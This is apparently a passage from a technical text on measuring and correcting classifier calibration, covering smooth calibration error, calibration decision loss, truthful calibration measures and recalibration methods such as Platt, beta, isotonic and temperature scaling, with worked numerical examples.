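Smooth calibration error is the largest average product of the prediction error and a weight that lies between −1 and 1 and varies smoothly with the prediction. If some weights give an average product of β, shifting every prediction by β times its weight lowers the squared loss by at least 2β² − β² = β². This proves the first inequality. In the running example, the smooth calibration error is 0.06 and the gap is 0.0050, which lies between 0.0036 and 0.12. A similar result holds for log loss if the adjustment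 applies to the logits.

A network with a gap of 0.0001 therefore has a smooth calibration error of at most 0.01. Błasiok and colleagues suspect that the best current networks have small gaps, because an extra layer could make such an adjustment and training would have found it. This conjecture, which they call informal, concerns the loss on new data. A network that has memorised a small training set can have no gap on that set and a large one on new data.

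### When one number hides the fault

A Brier score of 0.2075 doesn't tell a developer whether to recalibrate the classifier or look for better inputs. Bröcker notes that one forecast's poor reliability can outweigh another's poor resolution, so even a ranking leaves the reason open. The usual reply is to report the decomposition as well, and the rain forecasts for Niamey show what this adds. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* splits the Brier scores of four of them, using the PAV fit to estimate the observed frequencies:

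| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European centre's simulations | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Past rain frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Simulations after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The simulations have the worst score, worse even than a constant forecast of the overall frequency (0.244), but they separate wet days from dry ones better than two of the other forecasts. Their weakness is calibration, which is easier to repair than discrimination. The correction in the third row removed most of the miscalibration but also some of the discrimination, though differences this small could be due to chance in a record of about 90 days.

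The reply has a limit, because separating the score into its parts requires bins or a fitted curve, even though computing the score does not. Murphy's formula is exact only if all the cases in each group share the same stated probability. The PAV version always adds up exactly, because it defines miscalibration as the drop in the score when the fitted frequencies replace the forecasts. But it fits the curve to the same cases it scores, so chance inflates both miscalibration and discrimination. In the running example, about 0.0010 of the reliability term of 0.0050 is noise, and the resolution term contains nearly the same amount. The score adds reliability and subtracts resolution, so this noise mostly cancels, making the total much more trustworthy than either part.

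## Measures built for stability and for decisions

The Brier score mixes calibration with resolution, and ECE can jump from 0 to almost 0.5 when two predictions move by 0.001. Theoretical computer scientists have therefore looked for better-behaved measures of calibration alone. Gopalan and Hu list four things that such a measure should do:

1. If the measured error is small, users should lose little by trusting the predictions.
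2. A developer should be able to estimate it from a modest number of cases with modest computing power.
3. A tiny change in the predictions should change it only slightly.
4. It should extend to more than two classes.

ECE meets only the first requirement. No known measure meets all four, and Gopalan and Hu wonder whether any measure can. Most of the newer measures concern a single yes-or-no event, such as whether the label is right, so they work for confidence values but not for full calibration.

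### Smooth calibration error

ECE can be defined by giving each stated probability a weight between −1 and 1 and multiplying each case's error (outcome minus stated probability) by that weight. ECE is the largest average of these products that any choice of weights can produce. Weights of +1 where the event is more common than stated and −1 where it is less common produce this largest average.

Smooth calibration error, which Sham Kakade and Dean Foster introduced in 2008, is the same maximum, but two probabilities that differ by d must have weights that differ by at most d. In the running example, no confidence value is too low, so a constant weight of −1 gives the maximum and the smooth error equals the ECE.

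The earlier pair of predictions, 0.499 for a case with outcome 0 and 0.501 for a case with outcome 1, has an ECE of 0.499, which comes from weights of −1 and +1. Under the smoothness restriction, the two weights can differ by at most 0.002, so the largest possible average is 0.5 × 0.499 × 0.002, or about 0.0005.

Gopalan and Hu prove that if the predictions change by d on average, the smooth error changes by at most 2d. It is also easy to estimate, because the sampling error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases. They count the smooth error as meeting the first three requirements, though it meets the first only weakly.

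The same restriction causes the measure's weakness. In the earlier bin, 92% of labels were right at confidence 0.82 and 78% at 0.88. The ECE is 0.10, but the smooth error is only 0.003, because the two opposite errors are so close together that they nearly cancel. Yet both errors mislead a user with a threshold of 0.85.

### Distance to the nearest calibrated predictor

Neither 0.499 nor 0.0005 is obviously the fairer figure for the two cases. In 2023 Jarosław Błasiok and colleagues proposed a reference point, the distance to calibration, which is the smallest average change in the predictions that would make the predictor perfectly calibrated. Moving both predictions to 0.5 is enough here, so the distance is 0.001. ECE is the average size of one particular change, replacing each prediction with the observed frequency of the event, but a smaller change is often enough to calibrate the predictor.

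But the distance depends on facts that don't appear in the predictions. Gopalan and Hu show this with a construction, applied here to 1,200 cases. A predictor assigns a probability of 0.4 to 600 cases and 0.6 to the other 600, and the event happens in half of each group. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, the nearest calibrated predictor assigns 0.5 to all of them, at a distance of 0.1. But suppose some feature identifies 100 cases in the first group where the event always happens and 100 in the second where it never does. Moving only these 200 cases to 0.5 makes the predictor calibrated, because the event happens in 200 of the 500 cases left at 0.4 and in 300 of the 500 left at 0.6. The distance is then only 0.017.

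The record of predictions and outcomes is identical in both situations, so no measure computed from it can distinguish them. The smooth error does about as well as such a measure can. It is always within a factor of 2 of the shortest distance consistent with the record, and the longest such distance is at most four times the square root of the shortest.

People who prefer bins can use the interval calibration error, which is the binned error plus the width of the widest bin. The bins are the ones that make this sum smallest, so the choice is no longer arbitrary. The result is never below the distance to calibration. For the two predictions around 0.5, it is about 0.002.

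### Calibration decision loss

A distance describes how far the numbers are off, but not what that costs anyone. Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu proposed calibration decision loss (CDL) in 2024 to measure the cost directly. For a single decision, they define

loss = average payoff of the best rule for turning stated probabilities into actions − average payoff of taking the stated probabilities at face value

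CDL is the largest such loss over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. The range only fixes the unit, since otherwise switching from dollars to cents would multiply the loss by 100. By the theorem about best responses, CDL is zero exactly when the predictor is perfectly calibrated.

In the running example, the user whose reviews cost 2 each loses an avoidable 100 over 1,000 cases by trusting the confidence values. That is 0.1 per case, or 0.01 after dividing by 10, the cost of a wrong label, to scale the payoffs to the range from 0 to 1.

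Other users lose more, and the one who loses most has a threshold just under 0.85. A user would have this threshold if, for example, accepting a wrong label meant a loss of 1 and needlessly reviewing a correct one meant a loss of 0.177. This user accepts the 200 labels at confidence 0.85, of which 50 are wrong, and loses 50. Reviewing all 200 would have meant a loss of 150 × 0.177, or about 26.5. The difference of 23.5, divided by the 1,000 cases, gives a CDL of about 0.0235.

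Hu and Wu's bounds connect this to the older measure:

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

The lower bound comes from the user whose payoff falls with the squared distance between a number they name and the outcome. By relying on the forecast, that user loses the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the true frequency, which is at least ECE². For the upper bound, consider a user who decides by a single threshold. This user makes the wrong decision only if the threshold lies between the stated probability and the true frequency, and then loses at most twice the gap. Gopalan and Hu show that the same limit holds for more complicated decisions.

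In the running example, the bounds allow any value from 0.0036 to 0.12. Two examples show that neither bound can be tightened much in general. With an error of five percentage points, both examples have an ECE of 0.05.

- A forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain, and it rains on 55% of days. A user earns 1 for guessing the weather correctly and 0 otherwise. The forecast is a toss-up, so the user may as well guess "dry", and is right 45% of the time. Guessing "rain" would be right 55% of the time, so the loss is 0.10.
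- Another forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly from 5% to 100%, and each is five points too high. A user is misled only on days when the forecast is less than five points above their threshold, which is about one day in 20, and then only slightly. The CDL is between 0.0025 and 0.0027.

The first forecaster is nearly 40 times worse than the second for the worst-affected user, although the two have the same ECE. Errors that all occur at one stated probability can affect the same user every time, while errors spread over the whole range leave each user unaffected on most days. The two measures also differ in day-by-day forecasting, where Hu and Wu found a method whose CDL falls faster with the number of days than any method can guarantee for ECE.

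### Stability against decisions

For the predictions 0.499 and 0.501, the smooth error is nearly zero, but the CDL is 0.499. The user with the squared payoff loses 0.499², about 0.25, because the best rule would replace the two predictions with 0 and 1. A user with a threshold of 0.49 loses about 0.48 by acting in both cases when they should act only in the second.

If both predictions were exactly 0.5, the CDL would be 0, so CDL is as unstable as ECE. Any measure that gives an upper bound on the loss of every such user must be large for one of these predictors, even though the other is almost identical and perfectly calibrated.

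This jump is less alarming than it looks, because people who trust the predictions do at least as well with 0.499 and 0.501 as with 0.5 twice, and some do better. CDL rises because these people don't use all the information in the new predictions, so it measures harm in the broad sense that Kathleen Kerr and colleagues defended for medical risk models.

U-calibration, which Robert Kleinberg and colleagues introduced in 2023, is closer to the narrow sense. It also takes the worst case over users, but it compares trusting the predictions with taking the best single action in every case, such as treating everybody or nobody. The U-calibration error of the two predictions is zero. In the running example, the user whose reviews cost 2 loses nothing by this standard, because reviewing everything also costs 2,000.

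A second problem with CDL is that no test set is large enough to estimate it. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated predictor whose outputs are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any finite sample, all the outputs differ, so a rule chosen in hindsight can map each one to the outcome that followed it. The CDL measured on the sample is at least 1/9, however large the sample, although the true value is 0.

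They turn this into an impossibility result, using two terms from work by Raphael Rossellini and colleagues. A measure is actionable if it limits what users can lose by trusting the predictions, and testable if a finite sample gives a good estimate of it. If users respond to the exact stated probabilities and any rule counts as a possible improvement, no measure computed directly on the sample can be both actionable and testable.

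Chatterjee and Barber state that their measure, rankECE, is both testable and actionable. However, its guarantee does not cover every user in the strong sense that CDL's does. They construct predictors whose rankECE is close to zero but whose mean squared calibration error is not. CDL is never below that error, so it is not close to zero for these predictors either.

### Fewer possible improvements

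One way around the impossibility is to consider only a chosen family of adjustments, each of which replaces every stated probability with another. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) defines the restricted CDL as the most that any user with bounded payoffs could gain from an adjustment in that family.

They prove that the number of cases needed depends on how complicated the family of adjustments is once each adjusted probability is reduced to "above the threshold" or "below the threshold". If the adjustments preserve the order of the probabilities, the cases above the threshold are those whose original probability is above some cutoff. A modest sample is enough for sets this simple, and also when the cases above the threshold may form a few separate intervals.

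Allowing all smooth adjustments makes estimation impossible, even though they look equally harmless. A slowly changing function can make tiny wobbles around the threshold and cross it any number of times, so it can separate the cases in almost any way. Smooth calibration error avoids this problem because a tiny wobble in the weights has only a tiny effect on it.

When only order-preserving adjustments are allowed, the measure limits how much any user could gain by relabelling the probabilities, for every decision with bounded payoffs. It does not limit gains from rules that change the order. In the bin with confidence values 0.82 and 0.88, the user with a threshold of 0.85 should accept the lower group and review the higher one. An order-preserving rule can at best treat both groups alike, which recovers only half of the loss, so the restricted measure misses the other half.

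The restriction also does not make the measure stable. Mapping 0.499 to 0 and 0.501 to 1 preserves their order, so the restricted CDL of those two predictions is still 0.499.

Rossellini and colleagues had already found a simple way to check the order-preserving case. To compute their cutoff calibration error, they add up the errors of all cases in each range of stated probabilities, divide each sum by the total number of cases, and take the largest result. The restricted CDL is at most twice this number, which is 0.06 in the running example.

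### Rounding before acting

Bairaktari and colleagues keep every possible rule in the comparison and instead change how people use the predictions. Users randomly round each stated probability before acting on it. With a grid of 64ths, for instance, 0.499 becomes 32/64 with probability 0.936 and 31/64 otherwise, so the rounded value is still 0.499 on average.

Soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL) starts by rounding the probabilities to a grid and approximating the CDL of the rounded values, ignoring errors smaller than a grid step. Finer grids reveal more error but leave fewer cases at each grid point. SCDL balances the two by taking the larger of the measured error and the step size for each grid of 2, 4, 8 and so on steps, then keeping the smallest result.

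If the SCDL is at most α, a user who rounds to a grid with steps between α/2 and α, and acts on the rounded probability, loses at most 4α on average compared with the best rule for the rounded probabilities. This bound holds for every decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the calibration curve. Estimating SCDL requires independent cases, and the error of the estimate shrinks almost in proportion to one over the square root of their number, which is close to the best possible rate.

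| Measure | Running example | Predictions of 0.499 and 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.06 | 0.499 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.06 | 0.0005 |
| CDL | 0.0235 | 0.499 |
| SCDL | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |

The two SCDL values are both 1/64 by coincidence. For the running example, the guarantee is a loss of at most 0.0625, although no user loses more than 0.0235 by trusting the unrounded confidence values. The guarantee also does not account for information lost in rounding, such as the perfect information in the third decimal of 0.499 and 0.501. This is probably a reasonable tradeoff, because few people would base a decision on that decimal.

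Binned ECE gives a similar guarantee to people who round their probabilities to the bins. What SCDL adds is mainly a saving in data. Bairaktari and colleagues compare how fast each measure approaches zero for a calibrated predictor as the sample grows:

| Measure | Users protected | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| CDL | all | no amount is enough |
| Square root of smooth error | all who add suitable noise or round | 16 times as much |
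| Twice the binned ECE | all who round to the bins | 8 times as much |
| Cutoff calibration error | those who consider only order-preserving rules | 4 times as much |
| SCDL | all who round to the grid | slightly more than 4 times as much |

Their experiments support SCDL less clearly than the theory does. On samples of 1,000 artificial cases, SCDL usually had the smallest standard deviation of the four measures they tested, but its values were often smaller too. In one setting SCDL was 0.036 ± 0.006 and binned ECE was 0.117 ± 0.015, so binned ECE varied less relative to its size. They also reversed a predictor so that its probabilities ran in the wrong direction, and checked how well each measure tracked the loss of a user with a threshold of 0.35. Binned ECE tracked the loss best, SCDL tracked it moderately well, and cutoff calibration error no longer tracked it. This test put SCDL at a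 disadvantage because the user did not round.

Calibration decision loss (CDL) is at most twice the ECE, so with enough data, the upper limits on ECE that Ciosek and colleagues derive also limit CDL.

### Can a forecaster cheat?

A calibration measure is truthful if forecasters who know the true probabilities minimize their expected measured error by reporting them. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that ECE is far from truthful. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster gives a different number every time, so the observed frequency at each number is 0 or 1 and the measured ECE is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has a measured ECE close to zero.

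Binning reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the classifier in the running example were perfectly calibrated, its measured ECE would still be about 0.022 by chance, and predicting 0.75 for every case would lower that to about 0.010. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing all predictions with their average never raises the ECE, the smooth error or the distance to calibration, whatever the outcomes. This matters even when no one is dishonest, because a developer who picks the model with the lowest measured calibration error will tend to favour uninformative models.

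Proper scores are truthful, but they don't approach zero for a calibrated predictor. Hartline and colleagues constructed a measure that does both, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). Cut the range from 0 to 1 at a random point q. For n cases, it is

ATB = average over q of [ (sum of errors below q)² + (sum of errors from q upwards)² ] / n²

In the running example, the sums of confidence minus outcome for the five groups are 0, 10, 10, 20 and 20. A cut between 0.75 and 0.85 gives (20² + 40²) / 1,000², or 0.0020. The average over all cuts is 0.0032, compared with an expected 0.00017 for a perfectly calibrated classifier with the same confidence values.

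The measure is truthful because the variances of independent outcomes add. An honest forecaster's errors come only from chance, so the expected total of the squared sums is the sum of the variances, wherever the cut falls. Misreporting cannot reduce this amount, and any bias adds to it. The usual binned error with squared gaps also divides by the size of each bin, so forecasters can lower their error by crowding their predictions into one large bin. Equal-mass bins with random tie-breaking remove this incentive and make the squared version truthful too. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to many classes and finds that truthful errors give consistent results across different numbers of bins.

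ATB is also stable and quick to compute. But because it is closely related to the smooth error, it is nearly zero for the predictions 0.499 and 0.501 and gives the same weak guarantee for decisions.

The proof assumes independent outcomes, which suits a test set of unrelated patients better than a daily weather record. When outcomes arrive one at a time, forecasters can also exploit their past errors. Someone whose forecasts have been too low can forecast slightly too high until the errors cancel. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024), which introduced the concept of truthfulness, gives a case in which an honest forecaster's total distance from calibration grows with the square root of the number of days, while a strategic forecaster's grows far more slowly. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) defines a measure as fully truthful in this setting if honest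 reports have the lowest expected error for every joint distribution of the outcomes, however much one day depends on another.

A weaker requirement is that an honest forecaster's expected error be within a constant factor of the lowest that any forecasting strategy could achieve. Subsampled smooth calibration error, a variant of the smooth error, meets this requirement. U-calibration does not, according to *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025), even though it is built from proper scores. Each of these scores rewards honesty when it is fixed in advance, but U-calibration uses whichever score turns out worst once the outcomes are known, so it can penalize an honest forecaster for bad luck. Hartline and colleagues cite a proof by Qiao and Zhao that when outcomes arrive in sequence, no perfectly truthful measure can limit every user's loss relative to always taking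 the best single action.

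## How recalibration methods work

In the running example, labels with a confidence of 0.85 are right 75% of the time, and a user who trusts that confidence wastes 100. Recalibration corrects such errors without retraining the classifier. It learns a function that maps the classifier's outputs to better probabilities. The methods differ mainly in how flexible this function is. An inflexible function may be unable to correct the error, while a flexible one will fit noise in the labelled cases unless there are many of them.

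### Fresh cases for fitting and for testing

Nearly all the methods share four steps:

1. Train the classifier, then freeze it.
2. Run it on the calibration set, which contains labelled cases that played no part in the training.
3. Fit a function from the classifier's outputs to probabilities, usually by minimising the log loss on those cases.
4. Measure the calibration of the combined system on a third set of cases, the test set.

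Guo and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs. For each, they trained the classifier on 45,000 images, fitted the recalibration function on 5,000 and tested on 10,000. The function takes only the classifier's outputs as input, so a hospital can recalibrate a commercial model without access to its internal workings.

Reusing the training data in step 2 would make calibration worse. Large networks often label all their training images correctly, including those labelled with a confidence of only 0.7. A function fitted to these images would therefore raise 0.7 towards 1, even if labels with that confidence are right only 60% of the time on new images. *Beta calibration* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017) describes the extreme case, in which every training example has a different score. The function that calibrates the training data perfectly then returns 1 for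 each positive example and 0 for each negative one.

The test set also has to be separate from the cases used to fit the recalibration method. Histogram binning, one of the methods below, has an ECE of exactly 0 on those cases when it is measured in the method's own bins, even if each bin holds only three cases.

Setting cases aside for recalibration leaves fewer for training, which is a problem when the dataset is small. Kull and colleagues follow a procedure from John Platt's original paper on the subject. They split the data into three parts, train a classifier on two of them and fit the recalibration function on the third. They repeat this until each part has been used once for recalibration, so every case is used for both training and recalibration, but never for both with the same classifier. The final prediction is the average of the predictions from the three recalibrated classifiers.

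### Fitting an S-shaped curve

Platt proposed his method in 1999 for support vector machines, a type of classifier whose scores are not probabilities at all. Platt scaling turns a score s into

new probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

Platt scaling is logistic regression with a single input, the classifier's score. Its parameters a and b set the steepness and position of the curve, and are fitted by minimising log loss. *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, by Lin, Lin and Weng, later gave a fitting algorithm that provably converges and avoids numerical difficulties.

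Platt's formula is exactly right if the scores within each class follow a bell curve and both curves have the same variance. When we divide one density by the other, the squared terms cancel, so the log-odds of the class are a straight line in s. In this case, a equals the distance between the two class averages divided by the variance.

Platt scaling can do harm if we apply it directly to probabilities, which can't follow a bell curve because they stop at 0 and 1. No choice of a and b then leaves every probability unchanged. For example, if a perfectly calibrated classifier outputs 0.01, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.99 equally often, the best-fitting curve introduces errors by turning 0.75 into 0.82 and 0.99 into 0.95. The damage can be larger for classifiers that push their probabilities towards 0 and 1, such as naive Bayes, because those probabilities need to move towards the middle and the S-curve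 mostly moves them outwards.

The simplest remedy is to use the log-odds as the score. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 then leaves the confidence values unchanged, so a calibrated classifier can stay calibrated. We fitted this version of Platt scaling to the running example earlier as a diagnosis, and got a slope of 0.57 and an intercept of 0.11. Applying that fit to the confidence values brings each one within 0.03 of the accuracy.

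### Different corrections at the two ends

Platt scaling on log-odds still corrects high and low probabilities by the same factor. Beta calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced, uses two:

new probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × ln s − b × ln(1 − s) + c)))

Beta calibration is derived like Platt scaling, except that it assumes the scores in each class follow a beta distribution, which is confined to the range from 0 to 1. It converts a score s into a probability whose log-odds are a ln s − b ln(1 − s) + c. Any program for logistic regression can fit a, b and c, using ln s and −ln(1 − s) as the two inputs. If a and b are equal, the formula reduces to Platt scaling on log-odds. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, a probability of 0.95 falls to 0.81 while 0.05 stays at about 0.05, which would suit a model that exaggerates high risks but gets low ones right.

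An example from Kull and colleagues shows how overconfidence can arise and how beta calibration can correct it. A naive Bayes classifier treats its inputs as independent evidence. Suppose it receives three copies of an input that alone justifies a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. The classifier cubes the odds, gets 64 to 1 and outputs 0.985. Beta calibration with a = b = 1/3 and c = 0 takes the cube root of the odds and restores 0.8.

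A formula with three parameters can produce only certain shapes of correction curve. Silva Filho and colleagues recommend a method without a fixed formula when the classifier is severely miscalibrated and needs a complicated correction.

### Bins and steps

Histogram binning, which Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan proposed in 2001, sorts the calibration cases into bins by stated probability and replaces every probability in a bin with the observed frequency there. It uses no formula for the curve. If each confidence value in the running example has its own bin, its new value is the accuracy observed in that bin.

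Histogram binning groups predictions by confidence and replaces each score with the observed accuracy of the calibration cases in its bin. It can correct an error of any shape, but each new value depends only on the cases in that bin, so it is unreliable when the bin holds few. For example, if predictions in the bin at 0.85 are really correct 75% of the time and the bin holds only 20 calibration cases, the new value will be 0.80 or higher about four times in ten. A user who accepts predictions at or above 0.80 would then still accept these, as they would have before recalibration.

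Wider bins reduce the noise but lose information. Suppose we split the running example into two bins at 0.8. The top two groups together are right 80% of the time, so both get 0.80. This value is calibrated, but the user can no longer accept the better group and review the worse one, and the total cost goes back to 2,000. Berta and colleagues state the general rule that recalibration leaves the refinement error unchanged if different outputs stay different, but can increase it if some of them merge. A strictly rising curve therefore leaves the refinement error unchanged, while binning can increase it. Bayesian binning into quantiles reduces the dependence on any one choice of bins by averaging over many binnings, giving more weight to those that the data support.

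Isotonic regression uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm to group the calibration cases into bins, and takes the frequency of correct predictions in each bin as the new probability. With few cases, the new probabilities can be far off, especially at the lowest and highest confidences. In the earlier example with six predictions, the least confident prediction, at 0.55, was wrong. Isotonic regression would therefore turn every confidence of 0.55 into 0, and a single correct prediction at that confidence would make the log loss infinite.

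Isotonic regression has two common refinements. Centred isotonic regression assigns each pooled frequency to the middle of its block and joins the middles with straight lines, so that different inputs mostly keep different outputs. Venn–Abers prediction fits the isotonic curve twice for every new case, once as if its outcome were 0 and once as if it were 1. If 15 of 20 labels were right at some confidence value, and that value isn't pooled with its neighbours, the two fits give 15/21 and 16/21, or 0.71 and 0.76. The less evidence the data provide, the wider this interval. Berta and colleagues merge the two values with a standard formula. Here it gives 16/22, or 0.73, the same as adding one imaginary right label and one imaginary wrong one.

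Smoothing splines lie between the formulas and the steps. They can take almost any shape, but the fit includes a penalty for bending.

### First a curve, then bins

Few cases are enough to fit a curve, but no finite test set can fully verify the calibration of its continuous outputs. Histogram binning has a limited number of outputs, so its error is measurable, but it needs many cases. Kumar and colleagues combine the two in their scaling-binning method. It splits the calibration set into three parts:

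1. Fit a curve, such as Platt's, to the first part.
2. Apply the curve to the second part and choose bins that each hold the same number of the resulting values.
3. Apply the curve to the third part and, in each bin, output the average of the curve's values.

The third step needs less data than histogram binning because it averages the curve's values instead of the labels. Labels are all 0 or 1, so in a bin around 0.75 they have a standard deviation of about 0.43, and it takes many of them to get a steady average. The curve's values in the same bin might run from 0.72 to 0.78, so a handful is enough. The second and third steps don't use the labels.

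Histogram binning needs a number of cases proportional to B/ε² to reach a calibration error of ε with B possible outputs. Scaling-binning needs a number proportional to 1/ε² + B, ignoring a logarithmic factor. For an error of 0.02 and 100 outputs, these expressions come to 250,000 and 2,600. The actual numbers depend on unknown constants, but the advantage of scaling-binning grows with the number of outputs. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 calibration images and 100 bins per class, Kumar and colleagues found that scaling-binning had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning.

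The guarantee limits the squared calibration error to at most twice that of the best curve in the chosen family, plus ε². If no S-curve fits, more data won't remove the error, but the method lets users measure what remains.

### Temperature scaling on the running example

Temperature scaling is the simplest and most popular method for neural networks. It divides all the logits by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. Values of T above 1 lower the confidence and values below 1 raise it. For the chest scan with logits 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. As T grows, all three probabilities approach one third.

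With two classes, dividing the logits by T divides the log-odds of the confidence by T. In the running example, the log loss falls from 0.6146 at T = 1 to a minimum of 0.5923 at T = 1.585, then rises to 0.5958 at T = 2.

| Old confidence | Log-odds | Log-odds divided by 1.585 | New confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.532 | 0.55 | 0.018 |
| 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.596 | 0.60 | 0.004 |
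| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.667 | 0.70 | 0.033 |
| 0.85 | 1.73 | 1.09 | 0.749 | 0.75 | 0.001 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.86 | 0.865 | 0.85 | 0.015 |

The ECE falls from 0.06 to 0.014. The log loss can't go below 0.5914 without better discrimination, so fitting one number has removed nearly all of the calibration error. It has also made the first and third groups slightly underconfident, because a single temperature can't fit five accuracies exactly.

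The user with a threshold of 0.8 now sends the group that used to have a confidence of 0.85 to review, which lowers the total cost from 2,000 to 1,900, the cost of the best rule. Users with the other three review costs considered earlier (1, 2.2 and 3) can also rely on the new confidence values and match the cost of the best rule.

These results come from the same 1,000 cases used to fit the temperature, so they are slightly too good. Each fitted parameter makes the average log loss look better than it will be on new cases by roughly one divided by the number of calibration cases, which is 0.001 here. The temperature itself is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 1.9.

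Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that, at the best temperature, the observed log loss equals the log loss expected if the new probabilities were true. In the running example, the original confidence values imply an average log loss of 0.504, but the actual figure is 0.615. After the fit, both are 0.592. An alternative is to choose the temperature that makes the average confidence equal the accuracy, 0.69. That gives a T of about 1.5 and the same decisions at a threshold of 0.8.

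David Cox's 1958 test of calibration, the origin of the calibration slope, used the same formula to test the hypothesis that T = 1. Cox wrote that the "probabilities vary too much" in forecasts like those in the running example.

### One number or ten thousand

Temperature scaling uses a single temperature for all classes, so it can leave the probabilities for individual classes miscalibrated. In *Beyond temperature scaling*, Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) applied it to a network that classifies the CIFAR-10 photographs. The network's top-label calibration became nearly perfect, but its probabilities for one class were still wrong in the same direction in every bin, and those for another class were wrong in the opposite direction.

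A classifier gives every chest patient a probability of 0.4 of being healthy, 0.3 of having pneumonia and 0.3 of having tuberculosis. Of 100 patients, 40 are healthy, 50 have pneumonia and 10 have tuberculosis. Temperature scaling cannot correct the two disease probabilities, because they start equal and stay equal at every temperature. The temperature with the lowest log loss is exactly 1, which leaves all three probabilities unchanged.

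Vector scaling gives each class's logit its own multiplier and added constant. Adding 0.51 to the logit for pneumonia and subtracting 1.10 from the logit for tuberculosis produces the correct probabilities, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Matrix scaling also lets the new logit for each class depend on the old logits of all classes, so it can correct a classifier that confuses particular pairs, such as cats and dogs.

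Dirichlet calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced in 2019, has the same form as matrix scaling but starts from the logarithms of the probabilities, so it also works for classifiers that have no logits. With two classes, it is the same as beta calibration. Its fitted parameters are partly interpretable. For example, in a network that reads house numbers, one parameter raised the probability of the digit 2 whenever the probability of 8 was high, and the recalibrated network confused the two digits 26 fewer times.

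The price is the number of parameters, that is, of numbers to fit:

| Method | Parameters for K classes | For 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | 2K | 200 |
| Matrix scaling | K² + K | 10,100 |
| Dirichlet calibration | K² + K | 10,100 |

Guo and colleagues had 5,000 calibration images for CIFAR-100, or 50 per class. By the rough rule above, fitting 200 parameters to them makes the log loss look about 0.04 better than it is. Matrix scaling has about twice as many parameters as there are images, so the rule no longer applies, but the method can fit the noise almost freely. It left several networks with a larger ECE than before. For 1,000 classes it has about a million parameters, and the fit did not converge.

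Guo and colleagues concluded that any method with tens of thousands of parameters would overfit a small calibration set, "even when applying regularization". Regularization adds a penalty to the loss that keeps parameters small unless the data strongly support larger ones. Kull and colleagues disagreed. They penalized only the added constants and the off-diagonal weights, through which the logit of one class affects another class, and left each class's own multiplier unpenalized. With this penalty, both matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration often beat temperature scaling, even with 100 classes.

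In the large benchmark by Berta and colleagues, matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration barely improved on temperature scaling. But structured matrix scaling, which has as many parameters, had the best average result on the multiclass tasks. It penalizes the constants, the multipliers and the off-diagonal weights separately, and sets the strength of each penalty from the number of classes and calibration cases. So the number of parameters is a poor guide to how well a method calibrates unless one also knows the penalty.

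### One class at a time

An older approach, one-versus-rest, reuses the two-class methods. It fits a separate function for each class to estimate the probability that a case belongs to that class rather than any other. It then divides these probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1.

Rescaling the figures to sum to 1 can undo part of the recalibration. Suppose the three functions return 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 for a patient, and each figure is correct across all the patients who receive it from that function. Dividing by their sum, 1.2, gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which may all be miscalibrated. Rare classes are another difficulty. With 5,000 cases spread evenly over 100 classes, each function has only 50 examples of its own class, which is very few for isotonic regression. With Platt scaling, the approach needs 200 parameters for 100 classes, as many as vector scaling, and is quick because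 it fits each pair of parameters separately.

### Why temperature scaling keeps the label

Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same positive number, so the largest logit stays the largest and the predicted label never changes. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear method with this property. A linear method here computes each new logit as a weighted sum of the old ones plus a constant, as vector and matrix scaling do. The result also holds for Dirichlet calibration, which applies the same kind of formula to log-probabilities.

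Vector scaling can change the predicted label when two logits are close. Suppose two classes have logits of 2.0 and 1.9, and vector scaling leaves the first unchanged but multiplies the second by 1.1. The second becomes 2.09, which is higher than the first. Treating two classes differently will change the label for some possible input, unless the difference amounts to adding the same quantity to every logit, which does not affect the softmax output.

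Mattei and Loureiro therefore recommend temperature scaling, which keeps the labels unchanged, for very accurate classifiers, because a method that changes their labels is more likely to make them worse than better. But changing labels helps when the new ones are right more often. For example, vector scaling changes the label for the 100 chest patients from "healthy", which is right for 40 of them, to "pneumonia", which is right for 50.

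More flexible methods that keep the predicted label unchanged have to be nonlinear. Ensemble temperature scaling, for example, takes a weighted average of the original probabilities, the temperature-scaled ones and equal probabilities for all classes. Other methods use a small neural network to set a different temperature for each input.

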